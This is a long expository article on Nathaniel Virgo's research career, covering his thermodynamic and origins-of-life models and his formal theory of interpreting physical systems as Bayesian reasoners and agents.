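# Nathaniel Virgo's career, from artificial life at Sussex to formal theories of agency

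## Posts, institutions and collaborators

Nathaniel Virgo is a researcher in artificial life, the study of life and lifelike behaviour through computer models, robots and chemistry. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) makes the usual distinction between biology, which studies life as we know it, and artificial life, which studies "life as it could be". Candidates for the latter include cells with new genes, robots, and programs that exist only inside a computer. These need not look much like plants or animals, so researchers cannot take for granted what counts as alive. Virgo works mostly on this theoretical side of the field.

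Virgo received his doctorate from the University of Sussex in 2011 with a thesis on the thermodynamics of living systems. He then worked in Germany and Japan, longest at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo, and by 2025 he listed the University of Hertfordshire as his first affiliation. In his early papers he studied the physical conditions under which lifelike structures form. More recently he has studied when a physical system can count as an agent, meaning that an observer can describe it as forming beliefs from its inputs and choosing actions to reach goals.

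Virgo's recent work repeatedly uses priors and posteriors, as well as category theory. A prior is the probability a reasoner assigns to a hypothesis before taking a new observation into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them and how those maps compose.

The entry *Nathaniel Virgo* in a computer science bibliography lists at least 43 papers from 2007 to 2025. The full total is higher because the entry omits at least two papers from outside computing, one on statistical physics and one on the origins of life. His turn towards agency shows in the titles from 2021, when *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* appeared.

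Institutions gave exact dates for some of Virgo's posts. For others, the only evidence is his affiliation on a paper, which links him to an institution around the time of publication but doesn't show when the job began or ended, or its terms.

### Sussex

Virgo wrote his doctoral (DPhil) thesis, *Thermodynamics and the Structure of Living Systems* (Virgo, 2011), in the Department of Informatics at Sussex. His supervisor was Inman Harvey, known for evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve robot controllers through simulated selection instead of designing them by hand. In the acknowledgements, Virgo thanks Harvey first, then a dozen people whose conversation contributed to the work, and then his colleagues at the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics. The dozen include Simon McGregor, who is named first, and Tom Froese, both of whom later published with Virgo.

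Virgo's thesis dates from 2011, but sources differ on the month. Its title page gives July 2011, while the university's repository lists a "legacy posted date" of 23 March 2011. The current repository entry went up only in June 2023, so the word "legacy" suggests that Sussex carried the March date over from an older system. One guess is that the library opened a record when he first submitted the thesis, and that July is the date of the final version.

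By then he had been publishing for four years. *Entropy Production in Ecosystems*, one of his three papers from 2007, has the same title as the thesis's fourth chapter. He also did postdoctoral research in the same department, according to the university news item *Prize-winning paper sheds light on the origin of living systems* (Carroll, 2014), which doesn't include the dates of that research.

### Jena and Tokyo

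Virgo has been affiliated with two Max Planck institutes, which are easy to confuse. The earlier was the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena, where the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him in Axel Kleidon's research group, Biospheric Theory and Modelling. Kleidon applies thermodynamics to the Earth as a whole, so the group was an obvious fit for Virgo, given his thesis.

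The dates of his time in Jena are harder to establish. The Society's entry gives none and lists one publication, a paper on whether the first living things could already move. *Motility at the Origin of Life* (Froese, Virgo and Ikegami, 2013) lists Virgo under both the Jena institute and Takashi Ikegami's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. He most likely worked in Jena between Sussex and Tokyo, in 2011 or 2012, and finished the paper after moving, though the Jena and Tokyo posts may have overlapped.

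The Tokyo post is much better documented. Ikegami, a University of Tokyo professor who works on artificial life, led a grant project called *物理化学システムにおける自律運動と複雑さの起源の理解を目指して* (roughly, "Towards understanding the origins of autonomous motion and complexity in physico-chemical systems"). KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists Virgo as co-investigator on the project and as a foreign postdoctoral fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, so he held a fellowship under Ikegami. *Conservation Laws and Thermodynamics in Chemical Reaction Networks* (Virgo and Ikegami, 2013) also gives the university's Department of Arts and Sciences as the address for both of them.

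The project's grant ran from 1 April 2012 to 31 March 2015, though the fellowship itself may have been shorter. The grant paid 200,000 yen in the first fiscal year, 1,000,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third, which would fit a fellow who arrived late in the first year and left partway through the last. Virgo was still there in August 2014, when Carroll described him as "now at the University of Tokyo" in reporting that Virgo, McGregor and Ikegami had won the best paper award at that year's main artificial life conference.

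His Sussex connections continued after the move. Froese, whom he had thanked in the thesis, also listed Ikegami's laboratory among his affiliations. In 2014, Harvey and Virgo published a paper on group evolution with Nicholas Tomko and Andrew Philippides.

### ELSI

Virgo moved across Tokyo from Ikegami's group to ELSI, an institute for research on the origins of the Earth and of life. He joined between August 2014 and December 2015. The later date is an inference from the order of affiliations in *A Strategy for Origins of Life Research* (Scharf, Virgo and colleagues, 2015), a paper with 37 authors. Journals normally number affiliations in the order they first appear in the author list. The paper lists Columbia University first, which is Caleb Scharf's affiliation, and ELSI second, which by that convention belongs to Virgo as second author.

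ELSI was then part of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. That university later merged with another and became the Institute of Science Tokyo, so his 2025 affiliation line gives the new name, although he had not moved.

An undated ELSI page lists him as an Associate PI (principal investigator) and Specially Appointed Associate Professor. Japanese universities generally use "specially appointed" for fixed-term posts. The page does not show when he reached that rank or whether he began at a lower one. A second page, on another of the institute's websites, gives the same rank but describes his field as "A-Life & Origins of life", while the first page adds mathematics. The second page is also undated, so it is unclear which came first and whether the difference reflects his change of interests.

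Virgo co-wrote the introduction to the proceedings of the 2018 artificial life conference in Tokyo and a later journal piece looking back on the conference. He probably helped organise it, as people who write such pieces usually do.

### Leipzig and the paper on sharing out information

Virgo's second Max Planck affiliation, with the Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (MPI MiS) in Leipzig, began while he was at ELSI. MPI MiS recorded him as a "Visitor" from 9 to 13 September 2018, and its *People Directory* lists him as a "Scientist" from 7 June 2019 to 31 May 2020. The institute distinguished between the two labels, sometimes listing the same person under one and then the other as their status changed, so it counted his second stay as more than a visit. It is unclear whether Leipzig paid him or ELSI sent him there for a year, since he kept using his ELSI affiliation throughout. Jules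 Hedges, who works on applications of category theory, was also a scientist at the institute that year. Virgo took up the subject in his own papers soon afterwards, though the overlap alone does not prove an influence.

The main product of the Leipzig connection was *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (October 2019), written with Nihat Ay, of the same institute, and Daniel Polani, of the University of Hertfordshire. The paper divides the information that several source variables together carry about a target among the individual sources and their combinations. The standard scheme, partial information decomposition, splits the total into unique information (which one source alone supplies), redundant information (which several sources each supply) and synergy (which appears only when several sources are known at once). With three or more sources, no such measure can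 keep every term non-negative and also satisfy the "identity" axiom, a widely favoured condition on the case where the target is simply a copy of the sources. Ay, Polani and Virgo avoid this problem by not measuring redundancy. They write the total as $I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)=\sum_A I_A$, with one term for each set $A$ of sources, and treat the sets as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is information. The players enter one at a time, a combination only after all its parts, and each gets credit for the information it adds on entry. Averaging this credit over every permitted order gives each player's "fair share", a generalised form of the Shapley value, game theory's standard rule for dividing a joint payoff. If the target records whether two fair coins landed the same way up, either coin alone reveals nothing, so the pair gets the whole bit. If instead both sources are exact copies of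 a one-bit target, whichever enters first gets the bit, so each averages half a bit and the pair gets zero. Partial information decomposition would call that bit redundant, whereas the new scheme splits it between the two sources. Ay and colleagues accept that their measure is for this reason not a solution to the original problem.

### Hertfordshire and the present collaborators

The 2019 paper lists Hertfordshire as Polani's university but not Virgo's. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, August 2025) lists Hertfordshire first among Virgo's affiliations and ELSI second. His Hertfordshire affiliation therefore appears to have begun between October 2019 and August 2025. The affiliation line does not give his title there or how he divided his time between England and Japan. The 2025 paper is also the latest dated evidence for either post, so it is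 unclear whether anything changed in 2026.

Virgo's recent collaborators include both old colleagues, such as McGregor, and new ones. Like Virgo, McGregor did his doctorate and postdoctoral research in informatics at Sussex, and he was a Tutorial Fellow there in 2014. The two had published together by that year, when their paper with Ikegami won the prize, and they were co-authors again in January 2025 on *Formalising the Intentional Stance 2*. That paper is part of a line of research, much of it McGregor's, on what it means to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Virgo and colleagues build on this research in their 2025 theorem about systems that keep themselves or their surroundings within acceptable limits, and they thank both McGregor and Harvey for discussions that influenced it.

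Martin Biehl has been a co-author of Virgo's since at least 2015, when they both contributed to the origins-of-life strategy paper. Judging again by the order of affiliations, he was probably at Hertfordshire then, years before Virgo listed it as an affiliation. In 2025 Biehl was affiliated with Cross Labs, part of the Japanese company Cross Compass. He and Virgo shared a grant from the John Templeton Foundation for their work on agents.

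Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci began collaborating with Virgo later. The earliest paper that clearly links either of them with him is *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, from March 2025, which all four men wrote. The principle, from control theory (the engineering of systems that steer other systems), is that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. Baltieri works at Araya, a company in Japan. Capucci was an independent researcher in 2025, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

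## Thermodynamics and the origins of life

In his thesis, Virgo studied organisms and ecosystems as physical systems and looked for properties they share with non-living ones such as hurricanes and planetary atmospheres. All of these systems are driven by differences. Heat flows because one place is hotter than another, and a chemical reaction runs because its ingredients hold more usable energy than its products. Physicists usually hold either the difference or the rate of flow constant and work out the other. Virgo was interested in cases where the difference and the rate of flow depend on each other.

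### Negative feedback and maximum entropy production

The main case in the thesis is what Virgo calls a negative feedback boundary condition, in which the gradient driving a system shrinks as the flow through the system grows. His example is a flow reactor, a container that receives a food chemical at a constant rate and overflows, so its volume stays the same. The food builds up to a high concentration if nothing eats it, and to a lower one if organisms do. If, say, 10 grams entered every hour and the organisms ate 6, only 4 grams would leave in the overflow, so the steady concentration would be 40% of what it would be without life. A population that ate 8 grams would cut it to 20%.

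The Earth's atmosphere is in a similar position. Sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles, and the winds carry heat polewards, which reduces the temperature difference that drives them. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge found that he could reproduce the observed heat flows surprisingly well by choosing the ones that produced entropy fastest. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can no longer do work. His finding led to the maximum entropy production principle, the conjecture that some driven physical systems settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest.

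A model with two boxes, one for the tropics and one for the poles, is enough to show how the principle works. Each box absorbs sunlight and radiates heat to space, and heat flows from the warm box to the cold one at a rate $Q$. If the boxes have temperatures $T_E$ and $T_P$, the flow produces entropy at the rate

$$\sigma = Q\left(\frac{1}{T_P}-\frac{1}{T_E}\right).$$

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows, and zero again when heat flows so fast that the two temperatures become equal, so it peaks somewhere in between. If the temperature difference falls linearly as the flow increases, entropy production is roughly proportional to the flow times the difference, and it peaks when the difference is half its no-flow value. To take illustrative numbers, if the poles would be 60 degrees colder than the tropics without heat transport, the principle predicts that they will be 30 degrees colder.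 Ralph Lorenz and colleagues used a model of this kind, in which the heat lost to space rises linearly with temperature, to get good estimates of heat transport on Earth, Mars and Titan.

The calculation is attractive because it needs no information about the winds themselves. However, the principle can't apply to every system. For example, if an electrical circuit lowers its voltage as the current through a resistor rises, the resistance alone, not entropy production, determines where the current settles. Supporters therefore usually restrict the principle to complex systems that could settle into many different steady states.

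### Virgo's argument for the principle

The prediction also depends on which sources of entropy one counts. Sunlight comes from a body at about 5,700 kelvin, and the Earth absorbs it at about 300, which produces far more entropy than the winds do. The two-box calculation leaves this out. If one includes it, maximizing total entropy production predicts that the tropics and poles have the same temperature, which is plainly wrong. The mathematician Christopher Essex had raised this objection, and Virgo named it the system boundary problem. A theory of maximum entropy production has to explain why the boundary should include the atmosphere but not the sunlight.

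Virgo's answer builds on the work of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who treated thermodynamics as reasoning from limited information. Nobody can know the position and speed of every molecule in a gas, so Jaynes assigned probabilities to the possible arrangements. He chose the distribution with the highest entropy that fits the measurements, since any other would add assumptions that the measurements don't support. Virgo applied the same rule to predicting a system's later state, maximising its entropy at that later time given today's measurements and whatever is known about how the system can change. Because today's entropy is already fixed, the highest later entropy for an isolated system means the highest entropy production in between.

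The atmosphere is not isolated, though. The solar system nearly is, but applying the rule to all of it again gives the wrong answer of equal temperatures. Virgo addressed this problem by comparing two imaginary environments that heat and cool the atmosphere in the same way. In the first, heat flows from a very hot source into the tropics and from the poles into cold space, producing a lot of entropy on the way. In the second, ideal heat pumps deliver and remove the same heat without producing any entropy. Total entropy production peaks at a different heat flow in each case, but the atmosphere must behave the same way in both because its heating and cooling are the same.

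Virgo concluded that the prediction should ignore everything about the environment except its ability to supply the heat. He then applied Jaynes's rule to the environment. He argued that the vast majority of environments that could supply the heat flow do so while producing almost no entropy, so the prediction need only count the entropy that the winds produce. In practice, this means drawing the boundary as widely as possible while leaving out any process that can't affect the quantity in question.

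Virgo first published the argument in 2010 and presented it as a sketch of a proof. One gap is that he assumed, without showing, that the entropy of the probability distribution roughly equals the ordinary thermodynamic entropy in large systems. The argument also makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can always respond to a failed prediction by saying that the calculation left out some constraint on how the system can change.

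### The convection test

Five years after the thesis, Virgo helped to test the principle on a fluid heated from below, which several researchers had proposed as a prime example of it. Most of their studies had held the top and bottom temperatures constant. Under those conditions, entropy production depends only on the heat flow, so researchers couldn't distinguish a fluid that maximises entropy production from one that maximises heat flow. Bartlett and Bullock (2014), in *Natural convection of a two-dimensional Boussinesq fluid does not maximize entropy production*, used negative feedback boundary conditions instead. In their simulations, the heat flow settled far above the value that the principle predicts. A defender of the principle could still reply that the chosen settings had kept the fluid away from the maximum.

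Bartlett and Virgo (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Production Is Not a Steady State Attractor*, designed a test to meet that reply. They simulated a two-dimensional fluid between two plates on a grid 400 cells wide and 200 high. The lower plate received ten times as much heat as the upper one, and each plate lost heat in proportion to its temperature. The temperature difference $\Delta T$ and the heat flow $J$ through the fluid then obey

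$$J_{\text{in},a}-J_{\text{in},b}-2J=\beta\,\Delta T,$$

where the first two terms are the heat supplied to the lower and upper plates and $\beta$ sets how readily the plates lose heat. The difference falls in a straight line as the flow rises, as in the 60-degree example. Here, however, the plates' absolute temperatures can differ tenfold, which shifts the peak in entropy production from half the maximum flow to about 37% of it.

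Bartlett and Virgo kept the plates' settings the same in every run, so the peak never moved. They varied the fluid's viscosity and how easily heat diffuses through it. The 48 combinations they tried produced steady flows on both sides of the peak. If the fluid tended toward maximum entropy production, the flows should have clustered near the peak. Virgo had the idea of showing the results as a surface crossing a flat plane that marks the predicted flow. Bartlett, who ran the simulations and wrote the text, found that the surface crossed the plane without a bend or kink.

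A simpler comparison also counts against the principle. A fluid between a hot plate and a cold one can either stay still, with heat diffusing through it, or circulate. When the plate temperatures are constant, circulation carries more heat and so produces more entropy. When the heat flow is constant, circulation reduces the temperature difference and so produces less. The fluid circulates in both cases once the heating is strong enough, so it maximises entropy production in the first and minimises it in the second. Bartlett and Virgo found that heat flow divided by temperature difference was as high as possible under all the conditions they considered, and suggested it as a better candidate for what convection maximises.

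Bartlett and Virgo concluded that maximum entropy production is not a general principle of nature. Their new simulations covered only smooth flow, but turbulence had made no difference in the earlier work. A defender could still treat the fluid like the resistor, as a system whose properties determine the outcome, but then the principle could not be used to predict one of its best-known examples. The principle's successes with planetary atmospheres remain unexplained. They suggested that it may need a system with more freedom than their fluid had. The successes may also matter less than they first appeared to, because large-scale heat transport accounts for only about a tenth of the material entropy production in the Earth's climate, and most of the rest comes from the water cycle.

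### Simple metabolisms and separate individuals

Virgo's main claims about early life depend only on the negative feedback, not on the maximum entropy production principle. He modelled organisms as chemical engines that extract energy from food and use it to maintain themselves and reproduce. In the model, evolution favours faster and more efficient metabolisms, so the population eats more and leaves less energy in its surroundings.

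The same reasoning suggests that the first organisms could maintain themselves more easily. Before anything ate them, energy-rich molecules made by sunlight or volcanic heat could have built up to very high concentrations, at least in places such as lakes. An organism that gets twice as much energy from each gram of food can process it half as fast and still maintain itself. Slow, inefficient metabolisms could therefore have survived then, although they could not survive now. As better metabolisms evolved, they used up the rich supply that the simpler ones needed. This would help explain why even the simplest modern cells contain such elaborate machinery. The argument assumes that the food molecules were stable enough to accumulate, which can't be determined from the model. Virgo also considered what might stop consumption from rising forever, including predators, shortages of other nutrients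 and restraint among related organisms.

Negative feedback may also have helped to produce organisms in the first place. Virgo uses "individuation" to mean the splitting of living or lifelike matter into distinct organisms or units. He describes an organism as an "individuated, precarious dissipative structure". A dissipative structure is a pattern that lasts only while energy or matter flows through it, and it is precarious if it can break down for good. This description also fits a hurricane, so it does not define life.

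Virgo's main example is the Gray-Scott system, a standard reaction-diffusion system, in which chemicals spread out and react with one another. It contains a food chemical and an autocatalyst, which speeds up its own production from the food and gradually decays. With suitable settings, the autocatalyst gathers into separate spots. Each spot uses up the food around it and is sustained by food that diffuses in from further away.

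Researchers normally get spots by choosing the settings by hand. Virgo instead made the food supply for the whole system fall as total consumption rose. The autocatalyst then broke up into spots by itself, probably because it grows until food is too scarce to support it everywhere, while isolated spots can still draw on the unused food between them. Virgo got more complex individuals from two autocatalysts that needed each other but also competed. In another version, he gave the spots a basic form of heredity and occasionally wiped out random patches on one side of the simulated area to make conditions differ between the two sides.

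### Pask's ear

The last model in the thesis uses positive feedback. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed electric current through a solution of metal salts, which made metal threads grow between the electrodes. He supplied more current when the threads responded to sound, and they eventually formed an "ear" that could distinguish between two tones, even though he had not designed its parts.

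Virgo built a much simpler computer model to study how this kind of growth could work. Droplets pass through the system one after another and leave trails of moisture. The system receives a stronger drive when it behaves in the desired way. The trails vary at random, and variations that improve the behaviour bring in more flow, which reinforces them, while others fade. Over ten independent runs, accuracy increased with time. Unlike natural selection, the process needs no population of competing copies, because a single structure adapts as it grows. Virgo thought a similar process might contribute to the development of living organisms.

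### Where autocatalysis comes from

The spot models begin with an autocatalyst already present. After moving to Tokyo, Virgo worked with Ikegami and McGregor on how autocatalysis could arise. Earlier theorists, notably Stuart Kauffman, had mostly studied large molecules that act like enzymes. Virgo, Ikegami and McGregor used ordinary reactions between much simpler molecules in their journal article *Complex Autocatalysis in Simple Chemistries* (2016). *Defining Autocatalysis in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021) cites it alongside Kauffman's work.

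Virgo and Ikegami had set out a basic version of the model in 2013. Its molecules are chains of identical units, written $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ according to their length. Two chains can join, and any chain can split in two, so the number of units never changes in a reaction. The net rate at which chains of length $i$ and $j$ join is

$$R_{ij}=a_i a_j-k\,a_{i+j},$$

where $a_i$ is the concentration of chains of length $i$, and $k$, which Virgo and Ikegami set to 10, controls how readily chains split. No molecule is a catalyst by design. Left alone, the mixture settles into equilibrium, with every reaction running equally fast in both directions.

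Virgo and Ikegami kept the system out of equilibrium by holding single units at a concentration of 100 and pairs at 0.1. At equilibrium, the square of the single-unit concentration would be ten times the pair concentration, but here it is 100,000 times the pair concentration. Single units therefore tend to turn into pairs by whatever route the longer chains provide. The longer chains started out very rare. When the maximum length was six or seven, their concentrations grew exponentially for about two time units and then levelled off. When the maximum was five or less, they did not grow exponentially.

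The six-unit case shows why. A chain of three can pick up three single units, one at a time, to become a chain of six, which then splits into two chains of three:

$$A_3+3A_1\rightarrow A_6\rightarrow 2A_3.$$

Each turn of the cycle doubles the number of three-unit chains, as reproduction would. The supply of single units and pairs is fixed from outside, so growth requires a chain to split into two chains of at least three units each, and six units is the shortest length that allows this. When the maximum length is seven, three-unit chains instead join to form six-unit chains and a different cycle drives the growth, so autocatalysis does not depend on one special reaction.

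Virgo, Ikegami and McGregor later proved mathematically that autocatalysis must emerge in such a model under the right conditions, as Carroll reported when they won their 2014 prize. McGregor told him that previous researchers had made "the wrong sorts of abstractions" and that the answer was to take energy flow seriously. *Mathematical modeling reveals spontaneous emergence of self-replication in chemical reaction systems* supports the result with a similar model, in which molecules are integers and reactions are additions. The model also gives each molecule and reaction its own energy, and autocatalysis still emerges in some cases without built-in catalysts.

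Both models are far simpler than real chemistry, and in the 2013 version, concentrations become unrealistically high as the maximum length increases. Virgo and Ikegami linked this to a well-known problem in origins-of-life research: side reactions turn useful ingredients into a mess of other products. Making autocatalysis easy does not solve that problem.

### Heredity without genes

Autocatalysis alone does not allow much evolution, because a mixture that can grow in only one way has no variation to pass on. DNA avoids this limit because each extra letter multiplies the number of possible sequences. In *Heredity in Messy Chemistries* (2015), Virgo and Guttenberg asked how much variety a chemical network could pass on without a molecule like DNA.

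Virgo and Guttenberg counted "autocatalytic cores", separate sets of reactions that can each sustain their own growth. To find them, they approximated the network by linear equations near a steady state and looked for independent patterns of growth. In a network without special structure, the number of cores rises at best with the logarithm of the number of chemicals, so doubling the number of chemicals adds at most a fixed number of cores. When they put a strong energy constraint on which reactions could occur, the number of cores could rise in direct proportion to the number of chemicals, which is the best possible case. If each core can be active or inactive independently, ten cores would allow up to 1,024 heritable states and twenty would allow more than a million. These are upper limits, so they don't show that any real mixture on the early Earth came close.

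Virgo also co-wrote *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), on how molecules could begin to cooperate before biological replication existed. The paper applies the theory of multilevel selection, in which competition within a group favours selfish members while competition between groups can favour cooperation. Virgo and his co-authors propose that this kind of selection was making chemical systems more complex before there were any organisms.

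### The body and the network

Virgo returned to the question of what separates an organism from its surroundings in a debate about autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that a living system is one that continually produces and maintains itself. In this theory, an organism is a network of processes, and researchers disagree about whether that network coincides with the organism's body.

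*Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (2020) argues that living beings are discrete bodies, and that the environment surrounds them but is not part of them. On this account, a body and its environment may together form a larger self-producing system, but the living being stops at its own boundary. Villalobos (2019) wrote in *Living beings as autopoietic bodies* that this was a theory of what living beings are, not an attempt to define the word "life".

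Virgo (2019), in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, took the opposing view. He argued that the network is distinct from the body and extends beyond it. The spots in his thesis illustrate this. A spot has no membrane, and it depends on food diffusing in from well outside the area where the autocatalyst is concentrated. If the organism is the whole network, it extends past the visible edge of the spot.

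This leaves the problem of why organisms have bodies. Without clear edges, neighbouring networks could merge, and an organism could lose the features that make it a particular individual. Virgo concluded that the body is a biological solution to both problems, because it keeps an organism separate from other organisms and its environment while still letting it interact with them, and it preserves the organism's individual character. In his later work on agents, by contrast, the observer chooses where to draw the boundary.

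## When a physical system can be said to have beliefs

From November 2021 to July 2024, Virgo and Biehl led a project on agency supported by a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, an American funder of research on large scientific and philosophical questions. In the project summary, ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, they asked when an observer can view a physical system as an agent. They wrote that "to some extent we have a choice about this", but while some systems allow a consistent interpretation as an agent, perhaps several, others allow none.

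### Machines and interpretation maps

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) set out the basic theory, which covers beliefs but not yet actions or goals. They define a "machine" as anything with a set of possible internal states and a set of possible inputs. At each time step it receives an input $s$ and moves from its state $y$ to a new state $y'$ with probability $\gamma(y'\mid y,s)$. This definition doesn't involve beliefs, and it could fit a thermostat or a computer program.

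To attribute beliefs to the machine, an observer adds a model and an interpretation map. The model describes how a hidden cause $h$ produces the machine's inputs. For example, $h$ might be the unknown bias of a coin whose flips the machine receives. The interpretation map assigns each physical state $y$ a belief, which consists of probabilities $\psi(h\mid y)$ for the possible hidden causes.

The observer can't assign these beliefs arbitrarily. If an input moves the machine from $y$ to $y'$, the belief assigned to $y'$ must be the one that Bayes' rule gives to someone who held the belief assigned to $y$ and then saw that input. Virgo and colleagues call this condition the consistency equation. When the hidden cause stays fixed, it requires

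$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

for every transition that can occur. Here $\phi(s\mid h)$ is the probability of the input if the cause is $h$, and $\psi_S(s\mid y)=\sum_h \psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)$ is the probability that the attributed belief gives to the input before it arrives. Dividing both sides by $\psi_S(s\mid y)$ gives Bayes' rule in its usual form, with $\psi(h\mid y)$ as the prior and $\psi(h\mid y')$ as the posterior.

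The hidden cause may also change over time, like the position of a moving car. Keeping track of such a cause is known as Bayesian filtering. The model then gives the probability $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$ that the cause changes from $h$ to $h'$ while producing the input $s$, and the equation becomes

$$\sum_h \psi(h\mid y)\,\kappa(h',s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h'\mid y').$$

### Two coin machines

Two of the paper's examples are machines that receive coin flips. The two coin biases in the second example come from the paper, but the flip counts and the probabilities calculated from them are illustrative.

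A counting machine keeps separate counts of heads and tails, each starting at 1. After 3 heads and 1 tail, its state is $(4,2)$. An observer can read this state as a belief about the coin's probability of heads, $h$. The interpretation map assigns the state the distribution Beta(4,2), whose density is $20h^3(1-h)$. The mean is 4/6, so the attributed belief gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If the next flip is heads, the state becomes $(5,2)$ and the belief becomes Beta(5,2), with density $30h^4(1-h)$ and a 5/7 chance of heads.

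This step satisfies the consistency equation. The left side is the old density times the probability of heads, $20h^3(1-h)\times h$. The right side is the 2/3 chance of heads times the new density, $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 30h^4(1-h)$. Both equal $20h^4(1-h)$. The machine only added one to a counter. Statisticians use the same shortcut when they choose a "conjugate prior", a prior from a family of distributions that they can update by changing a few parameters.

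A difference machine stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as weighing whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% coin by 3, since 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, 3 heads and 1 tail leave a difference of 2 and odds of 9 to 1.

The difference machine can't support the Beta interpretation. Two heads and no tails also give a difference of 2, but that history requires Beta(3,1), with a 3/4 chance of heads, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs under the same interpretation. The counting machine supports both interpretations, because the two counts also determine the difference. When it is in state $(4,2)$, an observer can attribute to it either a belief spread over every possible bias, which gives heads a 2/3 chance, or 9 to 1 odds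 between two particular coins, which give heads a 70% chance. The machine's internal workings don't favour either belief.

### Consistent, false and trivial beliefs

The consistency equation involves the machine and the observer's model but not the machine's real surroundings, so the beliefs can be consistent and false. If the counting machine receives strictly alternating heads and tails, the Beta interpretation remains consistent and the attributed belief becomes that the coin is roughly fair, but it never includes the alternation. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allowed this, since a system that reasons correctly in one environment might end up in another where the same inferences are wrong.

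Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues proved that a finite machine can have a non-trivial one only if some transitions are impossible. To see why, suppose any input could take the machine from any state to any other. In the consistency equation, the new state $y'$ appears only in the last term, which is the new belief. For an input that is possible under the old belief, the equation fixes that term, so every $y'$ must stand for the same belief. The exact probabilities of the transitions don't matter, only which transitions can happen.

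This condition is hard for a physical system to meet. If noise gave a finite machine a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other under every input, only trivial interpretations would remain. A theory of approximate reasoning might avoid this problem, but the 2021 version requires exact Bayesian updating.

If an input had zero probability under the attributed belief, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The consistency equation then allows any new belief, even one the machine reaches at random. Virgo and colleagues considered alternatives, such as leaving the belief undefined after such an input.

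Virgo and colleagues accept that adopting an interpretation always involves some choice by the observer. They compare their approach to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. But the observer can't choose whether a given interpretation is consistent, because that depends on how the machine's states change, which someone could in principle measure. This answers the objection that an observer could attribute any beliefs at all to a system, as the difference machine shows, but it doesn't establish that a system has one true set of beliefs. Virgo and colleagues also leave open that outside facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, could favour one consistent interpretation.

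### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also treats physical states as beliefs. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, including Friston, review it in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023). The principle applies to systems that can be divided into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The internal states encode probability distributions over the external ones. The system behaves as if it were minimising its free energy, a computable upper bound on how improbable its states or observations are. The paper uses "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, as Virgo does.

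The main difference is where the beliefs come from. In the free energy principle as its supporters formulated it in 2021, both the model and the interpretation map come from the statistics of the system together with its real environment. This requires assuming stationarity, meaning that those statistics no longer change. Virgo's theory doesn't need this assumption because the observer chooses the model separately. For example, the counting machine's counts keep growing, so it is never stationary, but it still has consistent interpretations.

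The free energy principle is broader in other respects, since it deals with approximate inference, continuous time and action, which the 2021 theory leaves out. It also takes its model from the real environment, which singles out one set of beliefs, whereas Virgo's theory may allow many. Virgo and colleagues found counterparts of their machine, model and interpretation map in Friston's work, but they did not know whether these counterparts satisfied a consistency equation of their own.

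### Adding actions and goals

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended the theory from reasoners to agents. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of the world directly. Each action can change that state, leads to a new sensor reading, and earns a reward that depends on the action and the hidden state. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A solution is an optimal policy $\pi^*$, which gives the best action for each belief about the hidden state.

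Biehl and Virgo gave the machine an output $\omega(y)$ that depends only on its state. They say that an observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if the attributed beliefs satisfy a consistency equation that allows for the effects of actions, and if

$$\omega(y)=\pi^*(\psi(y))$$

in every state. In other words, the machine always does what would be best given the belief that its state stands for. They propose to call the machine together with the POMDP an agent.

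They showed that such machines exist by building one from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The world has two hidden states, and the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the world is in one of those states. The machine takes one action when the number is below about 0.119 and the other when it is above. Each sensor reading changes the number exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

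The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Its actions need to be optimal only according to the model attributed to it, so a system can qualify as a rational agent and still do badly in its real environment. Dennett recommends taking the intentional stance when it improves on the predictions available from physics. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the observer already knows the physics completely, which they admit is a strong assumption, and ask whether beliefs and goals are consistent with that physics. They do not claim that their definition describes living organisms realistically, or that all agents are rational.

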